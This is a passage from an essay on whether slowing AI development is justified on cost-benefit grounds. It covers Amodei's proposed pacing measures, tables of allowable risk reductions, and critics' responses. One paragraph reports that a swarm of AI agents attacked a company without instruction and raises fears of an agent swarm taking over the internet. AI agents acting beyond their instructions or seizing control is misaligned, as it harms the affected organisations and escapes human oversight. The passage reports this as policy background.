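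Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should start from citizens' own interests, using the cost-benefit analysis that officials already apply to safety rules. Toby Ord's estimates for the next century are 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17 per cent chance of a disaster that kills five billion people or more. Spread evenly, the risk is about 1.85 per cent a decade, so the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a disaster in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

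Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments should spend much more on prevention even if future generations do not matter. They call the estimate of AI risk the most speculative, but a smaller risk could still justify a lot of spending. They expect a policy guided by cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as one devoted to the far future.

Shulman and Thornley also think governments should fund projects that mainly benefit the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, if citizens are willing to pay for them. People who care most about the future can try to persuade others to pay more, but Shulman and Thornley want them to accept the limits that cost-benefit analysis sets in politics.

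Their argument is about what governments can justify to voters, so it doesn't show that Bostrom is wrong about the value of the future. It also can't settle the length of a delay by itself. Stockpiling protective equipment costs money, but people may die because AI is delayed, and the first half of the formula has to include those deaths. Still, modest concern for the future can be enough to justify a delay. If citizens value the future as much as their own gain and *r* is 0.25, the stakes ratio is 0.75, and the ten-year wait in the example is narrowly the better choice at realistic death rates.

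### Amodei's extra year or two

On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked for much less, an extra year or two. In his first essay on pacing, he gave two reasons for the industry to slow down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

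He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states.

The formula shows how much a delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile if only people alive today count. The next table gives the highest risk that could remain after a two-year delay without leaving those people worse off overall.

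| Risk if people launch now | Highest risk after two years, 0.76% mortality | Highest risk after two years, 2.5% mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | No reduction is enough |
| 10% | 8.6% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 47.4% |

At the present death rate, two extra years must cut a 10 per cent risk to about 8.6 per cent to pass the test, and one extra year must cut it to about 9.3 per cent. Amodei expects the extra time to reduce the risk "greatly" but doesn't say by how much. A great reduction would pass unless the starting risk is low. Giving any weight to later generations makes the test easier to pass as long as *r* is below 1. His proposal therefore depends on researchers making real progress in the extra time, not on astronomical numbers of future people.

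Slowing AI development to gain time would be difficult. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Dario Amodei's call for a slower race, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The United States and China have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November sequel, but it would not slow AI development.

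In the sequel, he suggested a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly better model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The company also says that postponing the pretraining of its next model freed staff who helped find and fix over 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

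Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that these measures would gain much less than a year.

| Measure | Median delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Cut in a 10% risk that would justify such a delay for present people |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait for each improved model | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points |
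| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | 4 weeks | 0.05 points |
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | 0.005 points |

The last column uses the formula at 0.76 per cent mortality and, for the postponed run, Lifland's figure for dangerous capabilities in general. His estimates are uncertain, and he thinks the last one is slightly too low. They also measure only the delay in AI capabilities, not the benefit of fixing security problems. Still, they suggest that these steps would do very little medical harm, and that even a slight improvement in safety would justify them.

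Critics mostly complain that the steps are too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, but now thinks 85 would have been fairer, and he wants the car to stop. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

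Lifland's target is stricter than the formula requires. A two-year delay that lowered the risk from 10 to 8 per cent would be good for people alive today, but few would call the remaining risk very small. After those two years, people could decide whether to wait longer based on how much another two years could lower the risk.

Amodei opposes a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. Amodei's answer would separate his fear of rivals from his judgement about the medicine people would lose because of a pause. If he would still oppose one, his objection must rest on the benefits of AI or on his confidence that the remaining risk is small, and Mowshowitz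 finds no explanation for that confidence in Amodei's essay.
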